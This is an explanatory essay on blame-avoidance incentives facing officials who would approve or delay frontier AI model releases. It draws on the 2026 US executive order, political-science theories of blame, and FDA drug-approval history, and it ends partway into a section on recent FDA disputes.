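# Blame-avoidance incentives for officials who would approve frontier AI models

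## Who decides whether a frontier AI model is released

Blame-avoidance incentives are an official's reasons to choose the option that will bring less blame, even when another would serve the public better. They are strongest for people who must approve or block a risky product, since either choice can turn out badly. Most of what researchers know about them comes from political science and the history of medicines regulation. The problem reached artificial intelligence in 2026, when the US government began, without a licensing law, to influence when the most capable AI models could be released to the public. Officials may be blamed for a cyberattack carried out with a model they cleared, or for a company's lost sales or ground lost to China if they hold a model back.

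The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models now available. Because the definition is relative, the product that officials must judge keeps changing. The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead the field, followed by other American and Chinese developers. The models' skill at hacking alarmed Washington. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that can find security flaws in software. That ability can help a hospital or a bank repair its systems, or help a criminal break into them.

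### Approval and its weaker relatives

Proposals to license frontier models usually copy the approach of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this approach approval regulation. The regulator requires a firm to test its product before taking some further step, such as selling it, and uses the results to decide whether the firm may take that step. A drug company, for example, tests a molecule on animals and then, in phases, on people. It submits a very large file of results and may not market the drug until the FDA approves it.

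The agency can dictate how companies run their trials because it can refuse approval, and the trial results give it grounds for refusing. It probably sets a higher bar than firms would set for themselves, so they test more than they otherwise would. Carpenter and Ezell point out that firms also have reason to behave well, because a drug company's profits depend heavily on products the agency has yet to approve. An AI developer that releases a new model every few months is in much the same position.

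Several arrangements resemble approval regulation but give officials less power. An adviser gives an opinion that the developer may ignore. Under voluntary testing, a developer lets government staff examine a model but can still release it whatever they find. A government can also require testing or disclosure without taking the power to block a release. President Biden's 2023 executive order did this by requiring developers of certain large models to report test results. Recall happens only after a product is on the market and people have begun to rely on it. It is especially weak for AI because once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, no authority can retrieve the copies.

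An approval gate is any arrangement, formal or informal, in which a model's release waits for a government decision. Approval regulation is the formal and demanding version. An approving official is anyone whose consent, objection or advice affects whether a model is released, including many people who never formally sign off on a release.

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the FDA's method would suit frontier AI without changes. A drug regulator deals with an identifiable molecule and an identifiable company, and mostly knows which harms to look for. Toxicologists have established ways of measuring the probability of liver damage, for example. With frontier models, even the regulated product is hard to define. Harms may be too uncertain for anyone to assign them probabilities and may spread beyond the user, and many separate actors help build and deploy a system. Carpenter and Ezell take no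 position on whether approval regulation is efficient even for medicines. Their comparison does suggest that officials blamed for clearing a model would have much less evidence to point to than drug regulators, who can cite large trials with known error rates.

### The two errors

An official who decides whether to approve a product can err by clearing one that should have been held back (wrongful approval) or by refusing or delaying one that should have been cleared (wrongful refusal).

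| | Model should have been held back | Model should have been cleared |
|---|---|---|
| **Official clears it** | Wrongful approval | Correct approval |
| **Official refuses or delays it** | Correct refusal | Wrongful refusal |

Much of the literature calls these errors "Type I" and "Type II", but the labels are confusing because writers apply them in opposite ways. In statistics, a Type I error means rejecting a starting assumption that is true. The Type I error is therefore approving a dangerous product if the starting assumption is that the product is dangerous, and holding back a safe one if the assumption is that it is safe.

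The table simplifies what happens in practice. Developers often use staged release, giving a model to a small group of users before everyone else, and an official who asks for a long first stage has neither cleared the model nor refused it. An error is also different from a bad outcome, because an official can clear a model on good evidence and the model can still cause harm. The official may be blamed anyway, where blame means the judgement that a harm was avoidable and that a particular person or body is responsible for it.

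### The United States in December 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, agencies build a secret benchmark of how well AI models can hack, and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask the government whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. All of this is voluntary for the developer. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

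That disclaimer conceded little because, as Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* explains, Trump could not lawfully have created a permit system without a statute, and the order invokes none. The same article notes that the 30 days run before release to the trusted partners, not before public release, as is commonly described. The order does not define these partners or limit how long they may have a model to themselves. It also does not specify what happens if the 30 days end with the tests unfinished or with the testers and the developer in disagreement. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) concludes that a developer could apparently go ahead anyway, at the risk of legal and financial retaliation. The administration completed the detailed framework in August and has not published it.

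Under the order, the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's electronic-intelligence and cybersecurity agency, determines which models count as covered. The Director must consult several other officials but does not need their agreement. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the Director both helps set the standard and applies it, with no outside expert in a position to catch a mistake.

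The Treasury Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, design the benchmark and the voluntary framework with the NSA. Neither was an obvious choice. Treasury had very little involvement in AI policy six months earlier, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide for people considering government work. CISA had lost about a third of its staff and had no Senate-confirmed head. The National Cyber Director has a consulting role at nearly every stage, and runs a White House office that Congress created in 2021 to coordinate cyber policy. *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier, 2026) describes an office of 85 people with few powers of its own, whose influence depends on how much the president trusts the director.

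A unit of the Commerce Department had been testing frontier models before release since 2024, with the developers' consent. In June it was still called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump's preferred term for AI. The order does not name the centre and gives its parent institute only the right to be consulted. OpenAI and others argued publicly that a civilian body like the centre should evaluate models, rather than an intelligence agency. Later in June a House committee advanced a bill to put the centre into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

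The centre's standing has since become less clear. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would answer to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. By November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research, and had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

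None of these offices can forbid a release under the order. The strongest legal power over releases belongs to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls and which the order never mentions. Section 5(a) of the order leaves existing legal powers of this kind untouched. On June 12 the bureau directed Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its two most advanced models, which took both off the market for a time. Export law can apply to a model on an American server because giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as exporting it, even inside the country. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog describes the regulations as a strained fit for this purpose. The bureau could in principle have added the models to its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created an entry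 for model weights.

Observers disagree about whether all this amounts to an approval gate. A White House official told CNBC in July that the White House does not approve AI releases. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that denial along with two unnamed sources' claim that the administration was choosing who got access to the newest models. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, calls the result a licensing system in all but name. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* takes a position in between, noting that section 3(c) rules out an "FDA for AI" but that the secret benchmark is what a mandatory system would need. The critics have the stronger argument about what happens in practice. Two weeks after the directive to Anthropic, OpenAI held back the general release of GPT-5.6 at the government's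 request, so the request functioned as a gate, whatever its legal form. The arrangement is still not approval regulation as Carpenter and Ezell define it, because no developer has to submit a model for testing and the office that can block a release is not one of the offices that test models.

In October Trump added another body, the Super Intelligence Force, under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. It coordinates federal AI policy and reports to the president and the White House chief of staff, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

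### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union has more law but does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model. Under its AI Act, adopted in 2024, a developer must notify the European Commission of a general-purpose model powerful enough to pose "systemic risk", and must assess and reduce that risk. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce these duties by demanding information, evaluating models, imposing fines and, in serious cases, requiring a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Because Commission officials can order a recall but do not approve releases, they mainly risk blame for acting too late or too harshly against a product already in use.

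Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, often before release. It cannot block a release. Its staff can tell a company that a safeguard fails, but the company decides what to do about it.

China comes closest to a permanent approval requirement, but it covers public services rather than models themselves. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. A company may develop a model or use it internally without registering. The assessment focuses on forbidden content, especially political content, so a Chinese official's idea of a wrongful approval may have little to do with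 hacking.

### Kinds of approving official

The people at these gates hold their posts on different terms, and so have different things to lose.

An elected leader answers to voters and can overrule any official below them. Trump used this authority when he rejected an earlier draft of the June order that would have allowed 90 days for review.

Political appointees, such as Cairncross or Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, owe their posts to the president, who can dismiss them. Cairncross told the Senate at his confirmation hearing that he had no technical background in cyber, so he must rely on others to judge whether a model is dangerous. The NSA Director is harder to classify, because the president nominates the director, but the director is a serving general who leads a largely career workforce.

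Career evaluators test the models and report the results. They seldom make the final decision, and in principle they stay when administrations change. But they are still vulnerable. The former officials who described CAISI's new reporting line to the Associated Press asked for anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions.

A committee member is one of several people who advise or vote on a decision. Examples are the outside experts who advise the FDA on a drug and the national representatives who vote on some of the European Commission's draft decisions. A committee member can also be an appointee or an elected official. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists both Bessent, an appointee, and Vice President JD Vance, an elected official, as members of the new body.

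## What blame avoidance is

People blame an official when they believe that a harm was avoidable and that the official was responsible for it. Either belief can be wrong, so the public can blame an official for a harm that nobody could have prevented, or overlook an official whose carelessness caused one.

Officials can avoid blame by convincing people either that the harm was unavoidable or that someone else was responsible for it. Suppose criminals use a newly cleared model to shut down a hospital's computers. The official who cleared it could argue that the criminals would have got in with older tools, so holding the model back would not have prevented the attack. Or the official could concede that the harm was avoidable but argue that the developer chose to release the model and the government only gave an opinion. Anyone who fully accepts either argument has no reason to blame the official.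 Most people will be only partly persuaded, so blame usually shrinks rather than disappears.

Officials can also prepare such defences in advance. *The politics of distributing blame and credit* (Schönhage, Bækgaard and Geys, 2023) distinguishes reactive strategies, which politicians use after a bad outcome, from anticipatory ones, which they build into institutions beforehand to obscure who is responsible. Anticipatory strategies matter more in model approval, because the decision to clear, refuse or delay a model can itself be a way of avoiding blame.

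### Weaver's argument

Machiavelli advised princes to leave unpopular measures to others and hand out favours themselves. In 1986 the political scientist R. Kent Weaver developed a theory of this kind of behaviour. He argued that voters react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size, so a politician who takes something from one group and gives an equal amount to another will lose more support than they win. Politicians know this and want to stay in office. When they cannot both avoid blame and claim credit, they therefore tend to avoid blame, even if that means giving up a policy they think is good.

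A hypothetical policy benefits 100 people by one unit each and harms 60 others by one unit each, so it does more good than harm. But if people feel a loss twice as strongly as a gain, the politician faces 120 units of resentment against 100 of gratitude, and has reason to drop the policy.

The theory draws on two psychological findings, which Weaver (2013) distinguishes in *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap*. Loss aversion makes people more sensitive to losses than to equivalent gains, while negativity bias makes them pay more attention to negative information than to positive. Much of the literature on blame uses "negativity bias" for both. The difference matters to an official deciding whether to be more afraid of wrongly approving a model or wrongly delaying it, who needs to know which losses people will notice as well as how much they dislike losses. People can suffer a serious loss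 without noticing it. If officials delay a model that would have helped a hospital repair its software, and criminals then break in, the patients have lost something but are unlikely to trace it to the delay.

Weaver argued from these premises that politicians will often give up discretion, even when it gives them good opportunities to do popular things and claim credit, because whoever has discretion is also open to blame.

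Weaver described several strategies that work this way. Politicians can limit the agenda, so that a choice with obvious losers never comes up. They can pass the buck by having another body decide. If the decision has already gone badly, they can find a scapegoat, such as a predecessor or a subordinate, or jump on the bandwagon by switching to the popular side. Leaders of rival parties can also "circle the wagons" by agreeing on an unpopular measure and defending it together, so that neither can attack the other over it.

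Congress had some success passing the buck on military base closures. A commission drew up a list of closures that took effect unless Congress rejected the whole list, so no member had to vote to close a particular base. A commission on Social Security, the American public pension scheme, likewise laid the groundwork for 1983 legislation that stabilised the scheme's finances for decades. But that commission nearly failed, and Weaver counts far more failures than successes among such bodies. They work best when the parties roughly agree on substance and mainly want to avoid blame for an unpopular step.

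Politicians can also adopt a rule that produces the unpopular result automatically. Several European countries have passed laws that cut pensions or raise the retirement age as people live longer, which spares later governments from proposing the change. Such a rule only partly protects politicians from blame, because those who can set it up can usually suspend it. It becomes a weaker excuse once voters know that the government could have intervened. Swedish and German politicians both softened their automatic pension cuts as elections approached.

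### Hood's three families of strategy

In *The Blame Game*, Christopher Hood, a professor of government at Oxford, sorts the ways officials avoid blame into three groups: how they present events, how they design organisations, and how they shape the routines those organisations follow.

Presentation means using argument and publicity to change what people believe about a harm or about who was responsible. The White House official who denied that the White House approves AI releases was making a presentational claim. If the public believes it, people will blame the White House less when a released model causes damage. The official may have said it because they believed it, not to reduce blame.

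Officials choose who is responsible before a failure happens, and that choice affects who will have to explain it. A president could, for example, let a technical agency decide on each model, so that a bad release would be the agency's mistake. The president could still overrule the agency and would also have someone to dismiss.

Officials can avoid blame through their choice of policy, which covers what they decide and by what procedure. An agency might require any model that scores above a fixed mark on a hacking test to wait 60 days. The official who applies the rule can then point to the score and the waiting period instead of defending a personal judgement. An agency can also do less. If it stops giving opinions on models, nobody can accuse it of giving a wrong one, although critics may ask why it stopped.

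### How six British regimes responded to pressure

In *Risk regulation under pressure*, Hood and Rothstein (2001) looked for blame avoidance among British bodies that control hazards. They compared six risk-regulation regimes, meaning the organisations, rules and practices that deal with a particular risk. The six covered radon gas in homes, benzene from car exhausts, paedophile offenders released from prison, dangerous dogs, road accidents, and pesticide residues in food and drinking water. They focused on openness, which makes it easier for outsiders to trace a failure to whoever was responsible. Over about two decades, pressure to be more open grew substantially for only three regimes, those for benzene, offenders and pesticides. This is evidence against the common belief that all risk regulators now work under intense scrutiny.

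Hood and Rothstein then asked how the organisations in those three regimes had responded. A concern to limit blame and legal liability best explained the evidence. Three other patterns each fitted only some of it. In these, organisations complied, carried on as before behind a show of compliance, or retreated in stages as the pressure continued. Hood and Rothstein identified six ways in which organisations tried to limit blame and liability.

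| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Delay | Some EU countries took years to send the European Commission data on pesticides in drinking water |
| Rebuttal | The British government at first denied that its water broke the European pesticide limit, then said the breaches did not endanger health |
| Rebuttal in advance | Police and other agencies explained to residents how they managed offenders, without identifying any |
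| Reorganising responsibility | Agencies pooled information on released offenders and so shared the blame for any mistake |
| Written procedures | Officials used checklists to assess offenders, which they could cite if one offended again |
| Abandoning a service | Some local authorities refused to house offenders |

The regime for released offenders most resembles an approval process, since officials had to judge how dangerous someone was before any further harm had happened. A 1997 law required the police to record the names and addresses of child sex offenders. Once the state had this information, the public could more easily blame the police and probation services for failing to act on it. These services began to assess offenders jointly and follow written protocols. To protect themselves, they also leaned towards caution and classed many offenders as high risk, which increased the burden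 on some councils and housing organisations. Councils were also reluctant to house the best-known offenders, so central government created secure accommodation inside a prison for a few who were hard to place.

A frontier-model evaluator could behave similarly. Calling a doubtful model dangerous protects the evaluator if the model later proves harmful, while the delay hurts the developer and its customers. But blame avoidance also did some good in the British case. Agencies that had rarely shared information started to do so, partly because none wanted sole responsibility for a mistake, and they probably knew more about the offenders as a result.

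In the benzene regime, officials protected themselves by setting distant deadlines. In 1997 the government adopted an air-quality objective that would take effect only in 2004, by which time it expected better engines and fuels to have achieved most of the reduction. For drinking water, ministers' incentives changed when responsibility moved to private companies. While the state owned the water suppliers, ministers told them they didn't have to meet the strict European limit on pesticides if they met looser limits based on health. After the government privatised supply in England and Wales in 1989, ministers had less reason to hide breaches, and the government accepted compulsory monitoring and publication. Water companies went on to spend about £2 billion on compliance and passed the cost to customers.

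This evidence suggests a motive but does not prove it. In interviews with Hood and Rothstein, many officials working with offenders acknowledged that checklists gave them a defence. For other responses, they inferred the motive from the pattern. A checklist can also improve a decision, and a long deadline can reflect how long it takes to replace a country's cars. Hood and Rothstein studied only three regimes under pressure and describe their conclusions as tentative.

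### Testing the premises

According to Weaver's theory, voters punish failure more than they reward success, and politicians act as if they expect this. Researchers have tested parts of each claim, with mixed results.

Schönhage and colleagues tested the second. In late 2020 they surveyed 1,073 local politicians in Norway, where municipalities run primary schools within national rules. They told a random half that their municipality's schools were doing better than those of comparable neighbours, and the other half that they were doing worse. Independently of this, they reminded half of the politicians that school results play a significant role in how people vote. The politicians then chose the most important explanations for the result, as many as they liked, from a list of five: school staff, parents, politicians in the local governing majority, local opposition politicians, and higher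 levels of government.

Among the politicians, 86 per cent named school staff, 61 per cent parents, 44 per cent higher levels of government, 37 per cent the local governing majority and 23 per cent the local opposition. School staff were the main choice whether results were good or bad, and politicians named them even more often when results were good. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that politicians take the credit and leave the blame to their subordinates.

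Politicians whose parties were out of power nationally cited higher levels of government as an explanation more often when results were poor than when they were good. Those whose parties were in power nationally did the reverse. Local rivals did not blame each other in this way, and members of the governing majority named themselves as an explanation for poor results more often than their opponents named them. Schönhage and colleagues attribute this restraint to the habit of compromise in Norwegian local politics. If they are right, rivals should blame each other more in a more combative system, such as the United States, but an experiment in one country cannot confirm that.

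The reminder about elections had no detectable effect on how politicians assigned responsibility. If Weaver is right that fear of voters drives blame avoidance, it should have had one. The finding weakens that part of his theory but does not refute it, since elected politicians already know that voters care about schools. Some respondents may also have sincerely believed that the other party's national government was at fault. The survey was anonymous, so it measured what politicians privately thought, which may differ from what they would tell a journalist.

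In *Pass the buck or the buck stops here?*, Miller and Reeves (2021) presented people in survey experiments with crises, some stylised and some drawn from real events, in which an elected executive either accepted responsibility or blamed others. Leaders who accepted responsibility kept more public support than those who blamed others, apparently because respondents thought better of their leadership.

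This finding counts against advising politicians to deny everything. It is less of a problem for Weaver's argument, because Miller and Reeves also conclude that executives do better to avoid crises. A leader who knew their results would still have reason to avoid decisions that might go wrong, and would change only what they said afterwards. For officials who approve frontier AI models, the finding is more relevant to what they say after a model is used in a cyberattack than to whether they approve it.

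Whether delegation reduces blame depends on who receives the task. *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure* (James, Jilke and colleagues, 2016) reports an online experiment about poorly maintained streets in England. Some participants were told that local politicians managed the work, others that a unit inside the council did, and others that a private firm did under contract. A further group was not told who managed it. People blamed politicians more when told that politicians were in charge and less when told that a unit inside government was, but contracting the work to a private firm did not reduce blame. This suggests that a president would gain more protection from blame by giving release decisions to a government agency than by leaving testing to private auditors, although street maintenance is very different from frontier AI.

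Opinion polls also show that people sometimes blame a government for problems in work it has delegated. Hood (2002), in *The Risk Game and the Blame Game*, cites British polls from a railway crisis in 2000, a few years after a Conservative government had privatised the network. In one, 80 per cent said that Railtrack, the private company responsible for the tracks, should take the blame, and in another only 24 per cent blamed the Labour government then in office. But 42 per cent held the previous Conservative government "greatly to blame". Privatisation seems to have protected the ministers who inherited it better than the party that had carried it out. When fuel prices rose the same autumn, 63 per cent blamed the British government most, even though oil-producing countries had limited supply and world prices were rising.

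Hood explains that a politician who passes the buck to experts is more likely to get a unanimous answer by choosing them from one school of thought, and unanimity makes it easier to hold the experts responsible if they prove wrong. But other experts are then more likely to contest the answer, and the politician who picked the panel shares the blame. President George W. Bush faced a version of this problem in 2001, when members of a commission on Social Security had to accept five of his principles before joining, and Democrats attacked the commission as stacked.

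Some politicians may not want to avoid blame. Flinders and Hinterleitner (2024), in *Why some politicians crave your rage*, argue that populists such as Donald Trump and Boris Johnson deliberately provoke their opponents. Supporters take the resulting criticism as evidence that the politician is on their side, so blame from one part of a divided electorate earns credit with another. They cite Trump's wish to be seen in handcuffs during the hush-money case, so that he would appear defiant in a prosecution he portrayed as unfair. They add that the tactic works less well in court, where clear rules limit what a defendant can turn into a spectacle.

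The article is an opinion piece supported by examples, and it does not measure how often the tactic succeeds. Most of the examples concern insults and broken norms. Supporters may enjoy those, but they seem less likely to react that way to a cyberattack that closes their own hospital. The argument is more plausible when the blame comes mainly from opponents. For example, a president might welcome criticism from safety advocates for clearing a model quickly, or from a large technology company for holding one back, as long as nothing disastrous followed.

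Weaver's premises also do not imply that caution is always the safer choice. During Britain's crisis over BSE, or "mad cow disease", the public blamed Conservative ministers for rash assurances that beef was safe. The Labour government that followed wanted to avoid the same blame, so it banned the sale of beef on the bone. Public opinion turned sharply against the ban as soon as it took effect. Labour ministers were blamed for overreacting, and people who defied the ban became minor heroes.

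### Other reasons for the same decision

Officials can have several reasons for holding a product back, and only some of them involve blame. Suppose government testers have examined a new model for 30 days. It finds software flaws somewhat better than its predecessor, and the testers cannot tell whether criminals would gain much from it. The responsible official asks the developer to wait another 60 days. Five motives could lead to that request, and what would make the official clear the model now depends on the motive.

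| Explanation | Why the official asks for more time | What would make the official clear the model now |
|---|---|---|
| Blame avoidance | After an attack, critics would ask why the official had not tested for longer | A superior takes public responsibility for the release |
| Risk aversion | The official would give up some expected benefit to narrow the range of possible outcomes | A limit on how much damage a bad outcome could do |
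| Precaution | The official believes that uncertainty about severe harm is itself a reason to wait | Evidence that severe harm is very unlikely |
| Legal liability | The official fears that a court could hold them or the agency liable for an attack | A law that protects both from such claims |
| Capture by industry | A rival developer that has influence over the official wants time to catch up | The rival no longer gains from the delay |

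Risk aversion is concern about the outcome itself, regardless of who is held responsible for it. A risk-averse official would want to delay a model that might be dangerous even if nobody could ever learn who made the decision. An official who cares only about blame might approve a dangerous model if delaying it seemed likely to bring more blame.

Precaution is a view about good policy, and an official can hold it sincerely even when it works against their own interests. The European limit on pesticides in drinking water was precautionary. It was set at 0.1 parts per billion for every pesticide, as close to zero as regulators thought practical, without waiting for evidence that a particular chemical was harmful at that level. The British officials who wanted to replace it with separate health-based limits disagreed with the principle, but breaches of the limit could also embarrass them. Either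 motive could explain their request, so the request alone cannot show which mattered more.

Legal liability overlaps with blame because a lawsuit must establish who was responsible for a harm. But the public may blame an official who broke no law, or never notice a failure for which a court orders compensation. Hood and Rothstein treat blame and liability together, so their study cannot show how much each contributed to the behaviour they found.

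Capture means that a regulator has come to serve the interests of firms it is supposed to control. It would ordinarily lead an official to clear the model, but the table gives the less familiar case in which an established competitor benefits from a strict decision. A record of which firms gained from delays would be more useful for detecting capture than a count of delayed models.

### From elected politicians to appointed officials

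Weaver's theory depends on elections, and most of the officials involved in approving AI models will never run in one. Hood notes that appointees do not face re-election and can sometimes turn public blame to their advantage, although some politicians can too. Voters cannot remove the NSA Director or a career evaluator themselves and can only press the president or Congress to act.

Unelected officials seem to avoid blame too. The police officers, probation staff and regulators in Hood and Rothstein's study were mostly unelected, and when they became easier to blame, they shared decisions, wrote protocols and erred towards caution. They had careers and professional reputations to protect, and many had to justify themselves to ministers or councillors who did answer to voters. An appointee in Washington has to consider how the president, congressional committees, colleagues and possible future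 employers will react. These people may not share the public's view of which error is worse. If the president minds a delayed release more than a small risk of a cyberattack, an appointee who wants to keep the job has reason to do the same.

Politicians can campaign on their successes, but an evaluator who correctly clears a safe model has done what the job requires and will seldom get public credit for it. Career staff therefore probably have even more reason than politicians to focus on avoiding blame. The exception would be officials whose agency rewards speed or who might later work for a developer.

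The experiments on politicians are a less reliable guide to what appointees should do once something has gone wrong. Norwegian councillors risked little by blaming a national government run by other parties, but a Treasury or White House appointee who blames the level above is blaming the person who can dismiss them. Miller and Reeves also did not test whether an appointee gains by accepting responsibility. The public might respect the admission, but it would also give the president a convenient scapegoat. Courting blame is an even worse option for career staff, who have no political base to rally when critics attack them.

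## Why drug regulators are said to fear wrongful approval more

Drug regulators have weighed the risk of wrongful approval against that of wrongful refusal for decades, and like most officials who judge frontier models, they are not elected. Critics of the FDA have long argued that its staff refuse or delay too many medicines because the public blames them for drugs that do harm and hardly notices the drugs that patients never get.

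*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, an essay hostile to the agency, illustrates the argument with an imaginary boy in Saginaw, Michigan. If a new drug's side effects kill him, reporters interview his parents, and blame falls on the company and on the officials who approved the drug. If he dies of a disease that an unapproved drug would have cured, his parents and doctors probably never find out. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

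1. People can identify the victims of a bad drug.
2. People cannot identify the victims of a missing drug.
3. Congress, the press and the public punish officials for the harm they can see.
4. Officials therefore refuse or delay drugs more often than patients' interests justify.

FDA reviewers are immune from negligence lawsuits, so the punishment they face is damage to their careers or reputations. Officials who refuse a drug have also had little to fear from the courts. Vincent Kleinfeld, a Washington lawyer who had worked for both the government and private clients, wrote in 1970 that barely one judge in a hundred would rule against the FDA once it called a product dangerous.

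### What FDA officials have said

The best-known testimony comes from Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA from 1973 to 1976. In 1974 he said that he could find no case in the agency's history in which a congressional committee had investigated a failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising approvals had been too frequent to count. He thought this made it obvious to staff that they were more likely to be criticised for approving a drug than for failing to approve one.

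Schmidt was speaking from recent experience. FDA employees had taken complaints about the agency to Congress, and according to the Ford Library Museum, Schmidt and several deputies were immediately caught up in the resulting hearings. Citeline's *Former FDA Commissioner Alexander "Mac" Schmidt (1930-1991)* reports that Senator Edward Kennedy was also investigating whether FDA reviewers favoured industry. Schmidt therefore knew what Congress was punishing, but he also had a reason to want fewer such hearings. His remark is good evidence of the pressure on the agency in 1974 but much weaker evidence of how reviewers responded. The pattern in Congress also changed. In June 1979 a House subcommittee held hearings on the FDA's approval process, and William Wardell, a physician who had criticised its delays, submitted a statement.

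Henry Miller, a physician who worked at the FDA from 1979 to 1994, led the team that reviewed human insulin made by genetic engineering in the early 1980s. The team was ready to recommend approval after four months, at a time when the average review took more than two and a half years. By Miller's account, his supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but refused to sign. "If anything goes wrong," the supervisor argued, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly."

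The supervisor was worried about how the speed would look but had no doubts about the insulin. A longer review would have removed that worry without producing more evidence about the drug. The FDA approved the insulin in 1982, about five months after the application arrived, so this refusal delayed patients' access by a few weeks at most.

Miller's story shows that at least one official at the agency acted out of fear of blame. The supervisor openly gave this fear as a reason, which suggests that colleagues would have accepted it. But Miller was a prominent critic of the FDA when he told the story in 2000, and one anecdote cannot show how often officials acted this way or how many harmful drugs the same caution kept off the market.

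### Who can see the victims

Some bad drugs produce identifiable victims. Thalidomide, a sedative that European regulators allowed in the 1950s, caused severe and distinctive birth defects. Miller's own example is the swine flu vaccine that the FDA approved in 1976, which left a small number of people temporarily paralysed. In both cases the injury was unusual enough for doctors to connect it to the product.

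The harm from the arthritis drug Vioxx was much harder to see, because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, which are common among people who have never taken it. Its maker, Merck, withdrew it in September 2004 after a trial in patients with colon polyps found twice as many of these events among those taking the drug as in the control group. David Graham, an FDA epidemiologist, attributed between 27,000 and 55,000 deaths to the use of Vioxx instead of similar drugs, though nobody could say which deaths these were. Yet Carpenter and Ting, in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, call it perhaps the most prominent wrongful approval in the history of drug regulation. People can evidently blame officials for deaths known only from a statistical estimate, although this estimate took about five years and a controlled trial to produce.

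The second premise holds for some missing drugs. Wardell estimated that the late arrival of one beta-blocker, a type of heart drug, led to more than 10,000 American deaths a year. None of those patients could have known they were among them. Carpenter and Ting find the estimate plausible but note that it lacked a rigorous statistical method and that they know of no later study confirming or refuting it. Officials can dismiss an estimate like this more easily than they can dismiss a grieving family.

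AIDS patients in the 1980s, by contrast, knew their diagnosis, knew that researchers were testing drugs for it, and had reason to think they would die before an ordinary review ended. *The FDA's Dr. Nos* (Cohrssen and Miller, 2016) recounts how activists stormed the FDA's headquarters. The Reagan administration responded by setting up a committee on cancer and AIDS drugs. The committee accepted that some drugs approved early might turn out to be useless or too dangerous, but said that patients with a fatal disease and no alternative were "entitled to make this choice".

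FDA officials resisted the committee's recommendations, and Cohrssen and Miller complain that its main proposals never took effect. But regulations issued in 1992 and a law passed in 1997 allow the FDA to approve a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate marker, such as a blood test, which is less conclusive than evidence that patients live longer or feel better. Carpenter and Ting describe these changes as a response to pressure from patients. Most of the later disputes involve the 1992 procedure, called accelerated approval, which usually requires the company to run a further trial to confirm the benefit.

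*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* treats AIDS as a rare exception because the sufferers were unusually organised and vocal. Families of boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease, were later just as hard to ignore. Cohrssen and Miller attack the FDA for withholding the Duchenne drug eteplirsen after a small trial with no placebo group, but the agency approved it in September 2016. Patients with a deadly disease can see quite clearly what they would lose if the FDA refused a drug already in trials.

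The drugs whose absence is truly invisible are mostly those that no company submits for approval. Carpenter and Ting had reliable information on 16,723 compounds that had reached human testing in the United States, and companies had submitted only 2,789, about one in six. Most of the rest presumably failed or were still in development. But if the expected cost of satisfying the FDA led a company to abandon a good drug, no official rejected it, so patients have no decision to protest.

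### When officials were punished for approving

In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug. Miller, in an article republished by the Genetic Literacy Project, describes a process very different from the one in the insulin story. Biogen had stopped its trials because the drug did not seem to work, but revived it three months later at the FDA's urging. Over the following year the company and the agency had at least 115 meetings, calls and email exchanges. The FDA's own statisticians had doubts, and its outside advisers strongly opposed approval.

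The agency approved the drug anyway, because it reduced a protein called amyloid in patients' brains. Nobody had conclusive evidence that removing amyloid slowed the decline of memory and thinking, and the FDA gave Biogen eight years to run a confirmatory trial. The company planned to charge $56,000 per patient a year. After an investigation, two House committees said the approval process was "rife with irregularities". Biogen announced in 2024 that it would stop selling the drug.

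Congress punished the officials for approving, as the third premise predicts. But much of the criticism was about the drug's doubtful benefit, its price and the agency's closeness to Biogen, so officials can attract blame for an approval even without a victim on television. The case is much harder to reconcile with the conclusion, because officials determined to avoid a wrongful approval could have justified refusing Aduhelm by citing their own statisticians and advisers. Miller finds the episode perplexing and guesses that a few senior officials cared so much about treating Alzheimer's that they ignored the evidence.

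### When officials were punished for refusing

Critics attacked FDA leaders in 2025 and 2026 for refusing and delaying drugs. The main targets were the commissioner, Marty Makary, and Vinay Prasad, who ran the agency's centre for vaccines and biological medicines. As of December 2026, this was the status of three of the disputes.

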